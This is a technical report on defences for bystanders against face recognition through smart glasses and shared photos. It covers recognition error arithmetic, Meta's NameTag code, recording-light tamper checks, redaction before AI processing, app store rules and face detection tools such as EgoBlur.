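# Protecting bystanders from face recognition in smart glasses and shared photos: the technical defences

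## How a stranger is identified from a picture, and who might do it

Face recognition software identifies a face in a picture by comparing it with faces already on file. Smart glasses are eyeglasses with a camera, microphones and a connection to a phone. The camera sits at eye level and points wherever the wearer looks, so a wearer with face recognition software can photograph a stranger and learn their name without raising a device. The technical defences range from a recording light on the frame to photos altered so that recognition models misread them. Each interferes with a particular step in getting from a picture to a name.

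In this report, the wearer is the person who operates the camera, usually on smart glasses or a headset. A subject is a person the wearer means to capture or is engaged with, such as a friend at the same table. A bystander is anyone in view who has not agreed to be captured, such as the diners behind the friend. Someone the wearer deliberately films against their will is both a subject and a bystander by these definitions, and software that hides everyone except the subject does not protect them.

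Such cameras are spreading quickly. Collins (2026), in *Your Glasses Shouldn’t Be Able to Dox Me*, puts 2025 sales of Meta's smart glasses at more than 7 million pairs. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites market figures in which shipments of glasses without displays grew 210% from 2023 to 2024. In the first and second halves of 2025, shipments were 110% and 139% higher than in the same periods of 2024, making roughly a sevenfold rise in two years from a small base.

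### From a picture to a name

Identification starts with capturing an image of the face. A face may be hundreds of pixels wide when photographed across a table but only twenty or thirty across a street, and blur, glare or a turned head can leave too little detail for the later steps to work.

The next step is face detection, which locates faces without identifying them. A detector returns a box around each face, usually with a confidence score. If it overlooks a face (a missed detection), recognition stops there for that person. Software that hides faces also starts with a detector, but there a missed face stays visible.

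The software then aligns each face by locating a few landmarks, typically the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, and rotating, scaling and cropping the image so that those points are in fixed positions.

A neural network turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its developers train it on many photos of many people until embeddings of the same person are close together and embeddings of different people are far apart. The trained network can compute a useful embedding for a face it was not trained on, so one photo is enough to add a new person without retraining. The stored embeddings, each linked to a name or a web page, form the gallery.

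The software compares the new embedding with each one in the gallery. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as arrows in space:

$$s(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The similarity of two embeddings is 1 when their arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the three-number embeddings (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2) both have length 3, and the products of their matching numbers add up to 8, so their similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89. For (1, 2, 2) and (2, −2, 1), the products add up to 0, so the similarity is 0.

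In the last step, the software reports a match whenever s ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold the operator sets. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly reports as matches. The software can also miss a true match, when two pictures of one person score below τ. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones, and no setting removes both errors as long as the scores of same-person and different-person pairs overlap. These scores tend to overlap more for pictures taken in passing than for passport photos.

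### False matches in a large gallery

Unlocking a phone takes a single comparison, between the face in front of it and its owner's. Naming a stranger takes one comparison for every face on file, and the errors add up. Let N be the number of stored faces and f the false match rate, and suppose that the stranger is not in the gallery, so that any match is wrong. The expected number of false matches is N × f. Each comparison comes out correctly with probability 1 − f, so if the comparisons are independent all N come out correctly with probability (1 − f)^N, and the chance of at least one false match is

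$$P = 1 - (1-f)^N$$

With N = 1,000,000 and f = 0.000001, the expected number of false matches is exactly 1 and P is about 0.63. Even at an error rate of one in a million, almost two in three searches for a person who is not on file return at least one wrong name. Out of 100 such searches, about 37 correctly return no match, 37 return one wrong name and 26 return two or more.

A false match can harm both people. The wearer may treat the stranger according to somebody else's debts, politics or criminal record, and the person whose name came up is elsewhere and never learns of it. The wearer can compare the stored photo with the face in front of them, but this check is weaker than it seems, because a false match is always someone the model rates as similar, and the two often do look alike. If the stranger is on file, the search returns the correct name and, on average, one wrong name. The correct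 name usually has the highest score, though a poor picture can reverse the order.

To bring P down to 1% at this gallery size, f has to fall to about one in a hundred million, which is a hundred times stricter and causes more missed matches. Shrinking the gallery is far more effective. With 500 stored faces and the original f, only about one stranger in 2,000 gets a wrong name. So a tool that recognises a wearer's acquaintances and one that recognises the public can have very different error rates even if they run on the same model.

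The formula simplifies in two ways. First, comparisons that share one new face are not independent, because some faces resemble many others. The average number of false matches is still N × f, but they are concentrated in fewer searches, with more wrong names in each. Second, f differs between groups of people. Collins notes that civil liberties groups have long warned that face recognition misidentifies people of colour more often. If f were ten times higher for some group, a search of the same million-face gallery would return a wrong name for nearly every member of that group who was not on file.

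### The Harvard demonstration and NameTag

In 2024 two Harvard students combined Ray-Ban Meta glasses with public databases of personal records and PimEyes, a public search engine that takes a picture of a face and looks for the same face on the web. Collins reports that they obtained strangers' names, workplaces, relatives and home addresses, and that they approached several people and confirmed the details in conversation without revealing how they had found them. According to a coalition letter to Meta, posted online by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026), a civil liberties organisation, the demonstration took place on the Boston subway and worked in real time. These accounts show that the method can work on strangers, but they give no success rate, so it is unclear how often it fails.

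The glasses performed only the first step. Services outside Meta's control provided the detection, embedding, comparison and gallery of web photos, so Meta could not have prevented the demonstration by leaving face recognition out of its product. 404 Media's *Well, Well, Well* describes Meta's angry response when the news site first reported such a pairing of glasses and face recognition, and cites a report by The Information that Meta itself was now working on face recognition for the glasses.

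On 13 February 2026, The New York Times reported from internal documents that Meta planned to add the feature, possibly within the year. EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, announced the same day that it had asked the Federal Trade Commission and state enforcers to stop it. Meta's internal name for the feature was NameTag. According to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026), engineers had considered two versions. One would recognise only people already connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms, and the other would recognise anyone with a public account on a service such as Instagram. The second would search a larger gallery, so by the arithmetic above it would name many more strangers, both correctly and incorrectly. More than 70 organisations urged Meta to abandon the plan. Meta told the technology site Engadget that its competitors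 offered this kind of product but Meta did not (*Meta warned by dozens of organizations*).

On 4 June WIRED reported that it had found NameTag's code in Meta AI, the phone app that works with the glasses. Android Authority's *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026) summarises the findings. Core parts had been in the app since January, and users had downloaded the app more than 50 million times. The code included three models: one to detect faces, one to crop them and one to turn them into biometric data for comparison with faceprints (stored embeddings) on the phone. These are the steps described above, implemented for a consumer device. A version from May used the friendlier name "Connections" and included an invitation to remember people the wearer had met.

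The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, confirmed the discovery by static analysis, which means examining code without running it. EFF found that each faceprint consisted of 2,048 numbers. At four bytes per number, a thousand acquaintances would take up about 8 megabytes and a million strangers about 8 gigabytes, which a recent phone could hold. EFF also relayed a test by another researcher, who connected a phone to a computer, added a face to the app's database by hand and found that the glasses then detected that face when it came into view. The parts worked, but Meta had not made them available to ordinary users, which explains why EFF could call the code active while WIRED called it dormant.

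According to PetaPixel, WIRED found that the code would crop faces that matched no one in the gallery, index them and store them on the phone for later processing. The phone would therefore store strangers' faces even if the gallery held only the wearer's friends.

Meta's spokespeople replied that nothing had shipped to consumers, that the company had made no final decision and that it was "not building a central face database". The last statement does not rule out a database on each phone. Meta declined to tell WIRED whether it had already created the face profiles that NameTag would use, or whether data on unrecognised people would ever reach its servers. Its vice president of communications said "the feature does not exist" when asked how the system would work.

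EFF established that the app's 5 June update removed the recognition code, the "Person recognized" alerts, the models and the databases. Meta denied that this was linked to the report published the day before, according to Constantin (2026), *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*. Meta would not tell WIRED whether NameTag might return. In August the patent office published a Meta patent application or grant. Cox (2026), in *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People*, describes a system that recognises people by face and makes a highlight reel of the wearer's evening. Companies patent many things they never sell, so this is weak evidence of a plan. In September two parents and their children, in Illinois and California, sued Meta over the unreleased software, according to The A.V. Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*.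 On 30 October Mangalam (2026), in *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*, reported that the US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey had written to Mark Zuckerberg about the glasses and given Meta until 25 November to respond.

### Four adversaries

A defence that works well against one person who might expose a bystander may do nothing against another, so it helps to distinguish between them. Most of what follows concerns four cases.

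Careless wearers can harm bystanders without meaning to. Collins describes a Manhattan restaurant worker who discovered that a customer's glasses had filmed him and that the video had more than two million views on TikTok. He was so uncomfortable that he stopped working front-of-house. Posting the clip had this effect whatever the customer intended. Careless wearers keep the product's default settings, so protections that are on by default are effective here.

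The hostile wearer wants the footage or the bystander's name and will work to get it. Women told CNN that men had secretly filmed them with smart glasses and posted the clips as pick-up content. One woman had told the man who filmed her that she did not want the video shared, and strangers later began to recognise her in public. Wearers have also paid to have the recording light disabled, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta’s face-recognition code raises new concerns about smart glasses* (2026). A hostile wearer can also use another camera or, as the Harvard students did, send the pictures to software of their choice.

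The company that processes the images receives whatever the glasses upload, and its staff and contractors may see it. A Swedish investigation, which Collins cites, found that outsourced reviewers of footage from Meta's glasses saw bank details and people undressing or using the toilet. Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* covers a lawsuit alleging that Meta secretly stores private videos from the glasses to train its AI models. The plaintiffs now also sue on behalf of bystanders, and no court has yet tested the allegation. On-device processing, which handles images on the glasses or phone before any are sent elsewhere, can reduce what the company receives. But the company also writes the software on the device and can change it with an update, as Meta did in both directions with NameTag.

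The third party gathers published photos from social media and other sites, computes embeddings from them and builds the gallery that others search, without ever coming near the bystander. Malwarebytes names PimEyes and FaceCheck.id as the major face search engines and says that recognition through glasses would depend heavily on what is already online about a person. Both engines let people ask for removal, but removal from one does not affect the other or anyone who has copied the photos. Even people who have never posted a picture can appear in the background of someone else's.

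These four often act in sequence. For example, a careless wearer publishes a photo, a collector adds the faces in it to a gallery, and a hostile wearer searches that gallery months later.

### Where a defence can act

Recognition works only if every step succeeds, so breaking any one step prevents it for that picture. The table lists the main opportunities to do so.

| Step | What a defence can do | What it depends on |
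|---|---|---|
| Capture | Warn people with a recording light, or block the camera | The wearer leaves the device as it came |
| Detection | Make a face hard to find, with something worn on it | The detector cannot cope with that covering |
| Alignment | Hide the face in the image before anyone else receives it | The hiding software finds the face first |
| Embedding | Change a photo so that the model computes a misleading embedding | The collector's model reacts as the designers expected |
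| Comparison | Keep the face out of the gallery, or restrict who may search it | Whoever holds the photos respects the restriction |
| Decision | Withhold the name, or raise the threshold | The operator of the search cooperates |

Obfuscation is the general term for changes that hide a face in an image, including a plain blur and Google's redaction of faces before AI processing. Cloaking targets the embedding step by making small changes to a photo that mislead recognition models but people barely notice.

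The steps also differ in how long a successful defence lasts. Blocking one capture protects a person only at that moment. Keeping a face out of a gallery protects against every later search of that gallery, but a single photo that gets in can undo this for years, since faces seldom change enough to make an old embedding useless.

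## Controls built into the glasses: recording lights, capture blocks and redaction before AI processing

A recording light is a small lamp on the front of the glasses that comes on while the camera is capturing. It gives people nearby who see it and know what it means a chance to object, turn away or leave, but it does not alter the image. Meta and Google both rely on such a light to protect bystanders from being filmed, and in 2026 both worked on stopping wearers from defeating it.

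The recording light on Meta's glasses is white and has no off switch. According to Meta (2026), it blinks briefly for a photo and keeps blinking throughout a video. The company also considered a loud shutter sound, but decided it was impractical to make one audible at a distance. Meta's white paper *Bystander Privacy* (2025) gives the light's size as 2 mm, up from 0.9 mm on the Ray-Ban Stories, Meta's first model. If those are diameters, the newer light has about five times the area.

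The recording light may still be too small. Meta says it tested the brightness for daytime use, but the Hamburg privacy regulator took a pair apart and found the light often too dim to notice, according to the marketing news site PPC Land's report on the regulator's study of 10 September 2026. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, adds in *Smart glasses* that visibility depends on the surrounding light and the viewing angle.

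Meta turns the recording light on for photos, videos and streaming, but leaves it off when the wearer asks the AI assistant about something in view, such as a menu to translate, even though the camera is in use. (On the Ray-Ban Meta model launched in 2023, the light comes on for every use of the camera because of how Meta built the device.) According to the white paper, people would stop noticing a light that blinked for long periods, and would then miss the recordings that matter most to them. That argument is reasonable up to a point, but it sorts camera use by the wearer's purpose, which a bystander cannot see. Camera use without a light could also increase. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Meta is testing prototypes that take a photo every few seconds, and that executives have discussed leaving the light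 off while they do. The plans could change, and neither Meta nor the wearer would have access to the raw footage.

### Detecting a covered or damaged light

A recording light doesn't protect bystanders if the wearer can disable it, and some wearers have. In response, makers have the glasses check the light and block the camera when the check fails.

There are two obvious ways to detect a covered or broken recording lamp. A light sensor beside the lamp can detect a covering because less daylight arrives or more of the lamp's own light bounces back. An electrical check can detect a broken lamp because the current through it changes. Either check needs a threshold, with the same kind of trade-off as in face matching. A strict threshold shuts off the camera when a wearer's hair accidentally falls over the lamp, while a loose one misses some tampering. Meta has not disclosed which method it uses.

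Meta introduced the check for covered lights with the Ray-Ban Meta, and the camera works again once the light is uncovered. On 7 July 2026 the company announced that the glasses would also disable the camera if they detected physical damage to the light. Quartz (2026) called this block permanent, though Meta did not say so in its post.

A further update on 27 August made the glasses check for a covered light throughout a recording instead of only at the start. *Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check From the Start of a Recording* (Kuo, 2026) points out that repeated checks use battery power, and that the interval between them determines how much a wearer can still record after covering the light. Meta has not published the interval. Face recognition needs only one good frame, and if the interval were one second, a camera running at 30 frames per second could save up to 30 frames before it stopped.

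*Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses* (Capelouto, 2026) reports the best figures on tampering, which come from Meta. The company said that wearers had tampered with less than 0.1% of all the glasses it had sold. Applied to the 7 million pairs sold in 2025, that is fewer than 7,000. Meta had disabled photo and video capture on thousands of pairs, so the block works on real devices, but its figures cannot include altered lights that the glasses failed to detect. Such cases probably exist, since Kuo cites a test by Engadget in August in which a very cheap method got past the check. The update later that month changed when the glasses check the light, and nothing Meta has published suggests that it made the check more sensitive. Alex Himel, Meta's vice president of wearables, described the contest as "a little bit of a cat and mouse game" and did not expect it to end.

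Part of the difficulty is that the device checks itself while in the hands of the person it is meant to restrain. Kuo contrasts Meta's updates with an Apple patent application, published on 13 August, for signalling recording with a sound instead of a light. A secure audio processor, separate from the one that runs apps, would generate the sound, and a secure microphone would verify that it had played. Altered apps could not fake that confirmation. Apple has not announced a product that uses this design.

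Companies and legislators are also acting against the sale of tampering services. Meta removes listings for these services from its platforms and takes legal action against sellers, and Google's shopping and advertising policies forbid promoting them. A California bill introduced in February would make it a crime to disable the indicator light on a wearable recording device used in a place of business, or to sell the means of doing so, with penalties of up to $10,000 for repeat violations (PPC Land).

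Google's glasses, developed with Samsung and two eyewear brands, go on sale on 10 December 2026. They block capture if sensors detect that the recording light has been covered or altered, according to a 12 November post by Shahram Izadi, who leads the product line (Izadi (2026), *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear*). Google had promised tamper detection in July, but eWeek's *Google’s Android XR Glasses Add Tamper Detection, but Key Privacy Questions Remain* (2026) complained that the company had not said what would happen when it was triggered. Samsung has also said that recording stops when the wearer takes the glasses off, according to Android Authority. This prevents someone from leaving them on a table to film a room.

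So far these are design goals. Pogorelec (2026), summarising Izadi's post in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*, advises organisations to test the tamper detection and face redaction themselves before allowing the glasses near sensitive material. Reviewers have had little time to do so. For *I tested Google's $395 Intelligent Eyewear smart glasses*, Brown (2026) had 30 minutes with the retail version, enough to judge the fit but not to measure an error rate.

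Even a recording light that nobody can disable leaves the bystander to decide what to do. A careless wearer may well stop when asked, but a hostile one can refuse. Some bystanders will not feel able to ask. Calli Schroeder of EPIC gave CNN the example of a worker who would not want to confront their boss.

### Redaction before the assistant sees the image

Redaction means removing information from an image before passing it on. Google redacts the pictures that accompany a wearer's questions to Gemini, its AI assistant. If a wearer in a crowded café asks what is on the board behind the counter, the camera takes a picture, software finds and hides the faces in it, and Gemini answers from the altered picture. Gemini therefore has no face to describe or compare, whatever the wearer asks. The images also stay out of the wearer's Gemini history, and Google says it does not use them to train AI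 or target advertisements.

The protection covers only those questions. According to KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, a reprint of a CNN report, it does not apply to photos and videos that the wearer saves, which keep every face intact. Meta makes the same distinction, but its promise about the assistant is vaguer. In its white paper, Meta commits to steps "like removing key identifiable information" when the assistant uses the camera, but does not specify whether that always includes faces or whether it happens before the image leaves the wearer's devices.

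| Use of the camera | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Photo or video saved by the wearer | Light on, faces visible | Light on, faces visible |
| Live streaming | Light on | Google Play bans apps that use the camera for social live-streaming |
| Question to the assistant | Light off, except on the 2023 Ray-Ban Meta; "key identifiable information" removed | Faces redacted before Gemini processes the image; light apparently off |

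"Apparently" is there because Google describes the light as a signal for material that someone can review later, which would exclude these questions.

Of the four adversaries, redaction mainly limits the company. If Google's version works as intended, Gemini never processes the faces of people who happen to be standing behind a menu. But any face the detector misses goes through unaltered, and Google has published no miss rate. Hiding the face also does little to protect someone filmed undressing, as in some of the footage that Meta's outsourced reviewers saw. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Meta filters such material to remove identifying details, but the scenes would still be intimate.

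Redaction before AI processing does little to stop a hostile wearer, who can save an ordinary photo and submit it to a face search engine. It also doesn't affect people who collect published photos, because users post pictures from their gallery, not the redacted copies sent to an assistant.

### What the Google Play ban can enforce

Google Play, the main app store for Android phones, bans other companies' apps from changing how the recording light behaves and from using the camera for real-time facial identification, Pogorelec reports. Apps must also ask the wearer, but not bystanders, for permission to use the glasses' camera.

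A store can reject or remove an app, which matters for careless wearers. Most people install what the store offers, so a ban keeps an app that names everyone in the room from becoming popular. It also deters companies that depend on the store for customers.

The ban is much weaker against anyone determined. Android phones can run apps from outside the store. An app can also send pictures to its developer's server and compare them with a gallery there, where Google's reviewers cannot inspect the code. The ban's "real-time" wording also allows a wearer to take a photo and search for the face in a web browser a minute later, without using a banned app. The Harvard students depended on outside services of this kind. Reviewers may also overlook inactive code. According to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026), Meta's inactive NameTag components stayed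 in its phone app until the day after WIRED reported them.

Google's terms of service go further than its store rules. Wearers must agree not to record people without permission or in sensitive places, and Google may disable the glasses of anyone who breaks this agreement. But Google would usually have to learn of a violation from a complaint, and a bystander who does not know the wearer's name would have difficulty making one.

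Izadi told CNN that Google had no plans to add face recognition to its glasses, now or in the future. Himel said that for Meta this was "not something we're looking to do right now."

### Stopping capture by place or situation

Google is also looking into disabling the camera in certain places. Juston Payne, a senior director of product management at Google, told CNN that wearers might get around this by putting their phone in airplane mode, and that tracking location raises its own privacy concerns. Researchers worked on the same problem in the years around Google Glass, the company's first smart glasses, and most of their systems did not use satellite positioning.

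PlaceAvoider, which Robert Templeman and colleagues at Indiana University presented in 2014, recognises a room from what a picture shows. The camera's owner first photographs the rooms to protect, such as a bathroom or bedroom. The software then compares each new picture with those rooms, using both distinctive details, such as particular objects, and the overall colours and textures of the scene. Because consecutive pictures usually come from the same room, it labels a whole sequence together, so nearby pictures can help identify the room in a blurred one. The owner reviews pictures from a listed room before any app receives them. The method worked on five sets of first-person photos despite blur, movement and obstructed views. It protects only rooms the owner has listed, so it would not cover a stranger's bathroom.

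Also in 2014, Franziska Roesner and colleagues at the University of Washington and Microsoft Research proposed world-driven access control, in which a sign or another object carries a policy such as "no recording in this room". A trusted part of the device's operating system detects the policy and changes what apps receive, either by stopping the video or by removing a person from it. Digital certificates, which the researchers called passports, let the device verify that a policy is genuine and can include code for recognising the object it applies to. Their prototype suggested that the approach could spare users many permission decisions. However, every maker would have to build in the trusted component, and a wearer could avoid the restrictions by replacing the operating system.

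Courteous Glass, by Jaeyeon Jung and Matthai Philipose, was an attempt the same year to use social cues to decide when a device's video camera should run. The cues would come from a far-infrared imager, a low-resolution sensor of body heat that can register people and their movements without recording recognisable faces. The work was an early step towards such a camera.

PrivacEye (Julian Steil and colleagues, 2019) put a mechanical shutter in front of the camera on a head-mounted eye tracker. While the shutter is open, software uses the video and the wearer's eye movements to judge whether the situation is sensitive, and closes the shutter if it is. Once the shutter is closed, the software has only eye movements to judge when to reopen it. PrivacEye tested the method on recordings from the daily lives of 17 people and reported that it could detect sensitive situations. An advantage of a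 shutter over a recording light is that people can see the lens is covered. But the participants labelled their own recordings, so the system learned what wearers consider private, which may differ from what the people around them would choose.

All four systems need a cooperative device, but BlindSpot (Patel, Summet and Truong, 2009) is equipment installed in a room that works without any help from the camera or its owner. A camera lens with a sensor behind it reflects light back towards its source, as a cat's eye does. The system illuminates the room, locates lenses by these bright reflections, and aims a pulsing light at each one to spoil the picture. The prototype distorted images from ordinary digital cameras. It is the only control here that would work against a hostile wearer, though only inside the equipped room. Smart glasses would be a harder target than the cameras of that time,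 because a tiny lens returns less light and the beam would land within a few centimetres of the wearer's eye.

### What European regulators expect of the makers

On 13 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted a statement on who is responsible when glasses record bystanders. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, exempts a wearer who films for purely personal purposes and shares the result only with a friend or relative, but not one who posts it on a public account. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) explains that companies that determine why and how personal data are processed must comply even if the wearer is exempt, and that they "should not rely on the users' actions" to do so. One of their duties is to tell bystanders what is happening to their data. Terms of service that require the wearer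 to ask permission therefore do not fulfil the company's own obligation.

In the board's example, a company's AI answers the wearer's question by analysing a picture from the glasses that includes other people. Meta leaves the light off for this use. Removing identifying details would reduce the harm, but bystanders would still not know that a company had received an image of them.

In the EDPB's press release, its chair, Anu Talus, called on makers to make recording obvious, for instance with bright lights, sounds, smartphone notifications or distinctive frame designs. She wanted warnings that are "reliable, hard to ignore, and always up to date." The 2 mm lamp that Hamburg's regulator examined would probably not meet that standard. The CNPD states that a light alone does not satisfy the law's transparency rules, partly because it does not always show every feature in use.

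The statement is guidance and is not legally binding, as the Danish newspaper B.T. notes in *EU-råd vil gøre smartbrillers optagelser mere tydelige* (2026), but national regulators, who sit on the board, can enforce the GDPR itself. The law may also change in the makers' favour. Soares (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* that EU member states support amendments that would recognise a company's "legitimate interest" as a basis for training AI on personal data and remove people's unconditional right to object. Bystanders in footage that reaches a company would then have less power to keep it out of training.

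## Finding and tracking faces in real time: missed faces, frame rate and battery

Software can only hide a face that it has found. Google's redaction of pictures for its assistant depends on finding faces first, as do nearly all the research systems that hide bystanders in live video. Bukhari, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *EvaluatAR*, describe the four-step loop that most of these systems run: sense, detect, decide and transform.

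```
for each frame from the camera:
    context = other sensor readings, if used        # sense
    faces = detect(frame)                           # detect
    for each face in faces:
        if should_hide(face, context):              # decide
            frame = obfuscate(frame, face)          # transform
    pass frame to the app
```

Systems differ most in how they decide which faces to hide. The simplest hide every face. An implicit system uses context, such as where the wearer is looking, to infer whom to hide, and an explicit system follows a preference the bystander has stated. In each case, the app receives the frame only after the system has processed the faces in it.

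If the detector misses a face, the software never decides whether to protect it, so a bystander's request for protection has no effect.

A face detector is usually a neural network that searches the image at several scales, and the software keeps the candidate boxes whose confidence scores exceed a threshold. A low threshold suits software that hides faces, because blurring a poster or a lamp by mistake does less harm than missing a person.

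Researchers usually report recall, the share of real faces that the detector finds. A face normally counts as found if the area shared by the detector's box and a hand-drawn one is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. This test is lenient for privacy, because a box over exactly the top half of a face passes but leaves the mouth and chin visible. That is one reason many tools enlarge each box before blurring.

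### Face size and distance

Distance limits every detector, because a face that covers too few pixels gives it nothing to work with. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou (2025), in *BLINDSPOT*, measured the effect on a Google Pixel 8 Pro phone that blurs bystanders according to signals they send. (Their system is unrelated to BlindSpot, the 2009 equipment that dazzled cameras.) In a frame of 1,280 × 960 pixels, a face was 215 pixels high at 1 m and 23 pixels high at 10 m. Apparent size is inversely proportional to distance, so the height in pixels at a distance of *d* metres is roughly

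$$h(d) \approx \frac{215}{d}$$

The formula gives 21.5 pixels at 10 m, close to the measured value. The detector needs a face of about 20 × 20 pixels, so it can detect faces only up to a little beyond 10 m.

The resolution was a compromise between range and speed. At 640 × 480, every face would be half as high and the range would shrink to about 5 m. A larger frame would extend the range, but a phone could not process 30 of them per second because of the extra computation and memory traffic.

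The saved photo may be much larger than the frame the detector searches. In a 12-megapixel photo of the same view, 4,032 pixels wide, every face is 3.15 times as high as in the detector's frame. The face of someone standing 12 m away is about 18 pixels high in the detector's frame, too small to detect, but about 56 pixels high in the photo.

*Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (Buettner, Azer and Flohr, 2026) cites evidence that people recognise unfamiliar faces no better than chance when the pupils are 10 pixels apart. A typical face, 16 cm wide with pupils 6.3 cm apart, reaches that limit in the 12-megapixel photo at about 20 m. A person between roughly 11 and 20 m away could therefore be undetectable in the small frame but still recognisable in the photo. Acquaintances or recognition software could identify someone from even farther away, since Buettner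 and colleagues warn that the limit does not guarantee protection against either.

The remedy is to search the full-size photo, in pieces if necessary, because many detectors shrink their input to a fixed size and lose the extra detail. The model that Buettner and colleagues used shrinks its input to 1,008 × 1,008 pixels, so they ran it on the whole frame and then on two overlapping square tiles. On their recordings of street traffic, adding the tiles raised the share of protected faces from 94.6% to 97.1%. Searching the tiles takes extra time, which matters little for a single photo but a lot for live video.

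Commercial services have similar limits. Google Cloud's *Person blur guide* gives a minimum size of about 2% of the camera view and warns that the service does not blur people and faces far from the camera. If the 2% refers to width, the smallest detectable face is about 26 pixels wide in a 1,280-pixel frame and about 81 pixels wide in a 4,032-pixel photo. With such a limit, a higher-resolution camera is worse for bystanders, because the faces the service misses contain more detail.

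### Missed faces in video

Video gives the detector many chances to fail. At 30 frames per second, a ten-second clip has 300 frames. Suppose the detector finds a particular bystander's face in 99% of frames and its misses are independent. The chance that at least one frame shows the face is

$$P = 1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

On average three frames would show it, and a face search engine needs only one good picture.

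In practice, misses usually come in runs, because a person in shadow or half behind a pillar is likely to stay there for several frames. If misses came in runs of ten frames at the same overall rate, only about 26% of clips would contain any, but each of those would show the face for at least a third of a second. At the extreme, the detector could miss 1% of people throughout the clip and find everyone else in every frame. A single percentage for a test set cannot distinguish these cases, although a missed person's face is visible for much longer in some than in others.

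A tracker links detections in successive frames that probably belong to the same face, and it can supply a position for frames in which the detector misses that face. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou link a new detection to an existing face if the centres of the two boxes are less than 0.25 apart, in coordinates scaled to the size of the screen. They keep a face's identity for up to one second after its last detection, which covers gaps of up to 30 frames.

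Live tracking cannot follow a face until a detector has found it. People entering the view are especially exposed, because the edge of the picture cuts off part of the face and detectors handle partial faces poorly. In a recording, software can also track backwards from the first detection and hide the face in earlier frames. Live video could do this only by delaying the picture.

Two recent datasets of head-worn footage rely on tracking faces both forwards and backwards through the video. For *EgoEMS* (2025), a collection of emergency medical scenes, the researchers first ran Meta's EgoBlur, which can miss partly hidden faces and faces in profile. They then ran a second, general-purpose detector and tracked its detections in both directions. For *RoboCap-10k* (2026), Hughes, Ali and colleagues recorded 10,000 hours of people at work using a hat with six cameras. With each detector allowed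 one false detection every 20 frames, the widely used RetinaFace found only 25.1% of faces in this kind of footage, and the team's own detector found 77.3%. To cover the faces their detector still missed, they also extended each track forwards and backwards into neighbouring frames.

### EgoBlur

Meta built EgoBlur to blur faces and licence plates in recordings from Project Aria, its research glasses, before researchers receive them. *EgoBlur* (Raina, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version, whose face detector proposes regions that may contain a face, then scores each region and adjusts the box around it. To avoid labelling a huge image collection by hand, the team ran RetinaFace over it and trained EgoBlur on the resulting boxes. Meta's documentation lists 23 million training images with 790 million boxes, or about 34 per image.

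Raina and colleagues tested the detector on about 260,000 hand-labelled faces from Casual Conversations v2, a set of videos of people from several countries talking to a camera, and about 23,000 from footage from the Aria glasses. For comparison, they also ran RetinaFace and MediaPipe, a fast detector that Google designed for phones.

| Share of faces found | MediaPipe | RetinaFace | EgoBlur |
|---|---|---|---|
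| People talking to a camera | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Glasses, colour camera | 53.3% | 90.5% | 93.8% |
| Glasses, greyscale cameras | 39.0% | 82.5% | 89.9% |
| Colour camera, poor light | 10.9% | 81.8% | 85.4% |
| Colour camera, face partly outside the picture | 5.9% | 37.0% | 43.0% |

EgoBlur missed 0.2% of the faces in the easy videos and 6.2% in colour footage from the glasses. The drop for MediaPipe is more worrying, because it missed almost half the faces in the colour footage and a maker would be tempted to run a fast detector like it on a small device. Both detectors also did poorly on faces partly outside the picture, so people have little protection as they enter the view.

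In the easy videos, EgoBlur's recall differed little between groups of people. It was between 99.7% and 99.9% at every skin tone on both of the scales that Raina and colleagues used, and between 99.7% and 100% for every gender category. The lowest recall for any country was 99.0%, for Vietnam, but the set contained only 392 faces from there, so EgoBlur missed about four. MediaPipe's recall varied more with skin tone. On a ten-step scale, it missed 3.4% of faces at the darkest step and 0.9% at the fifth.

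These comparisons are weak evidence about bystanders, because almost any detector does well on a person facing the camera in decent light, which leaves hardly any misses to compare. For the harder footage from the glasses, Raina and colleagues broke the results down by lighting, angle and obstruction, but not by age or skin tone. Gaps between groups could well be larger in that footage.

Meta released a successor, EgoBlur Gen 2, in 2025. According to its documentation, Meta further trained the first face detector on 250,000 images containing 316,000 boxes. Of these images, 160,000 came from second-generation Aria glasses, but they contained only 24,000 boxes, so most showed no face. Such images can teach a detector what to ignore. The *EgoBlur* project page lists three test sets for the new version, one of them internal, but gives no detection rates.

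According to the page, the detector takes about 21 milliseconds to process a 2-megapixel image on a graphics processor and about 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor. Live video at 30 frames per second allows 33.3 milliseconds per frame, so the detector is fast enough on the graphics processor but about 45 times too slow on the ordinary one. The face detector alone takes up about 400 megabytes. It suits a server or workstation that cleans up recordings afterwards, which is how Meta uses it.

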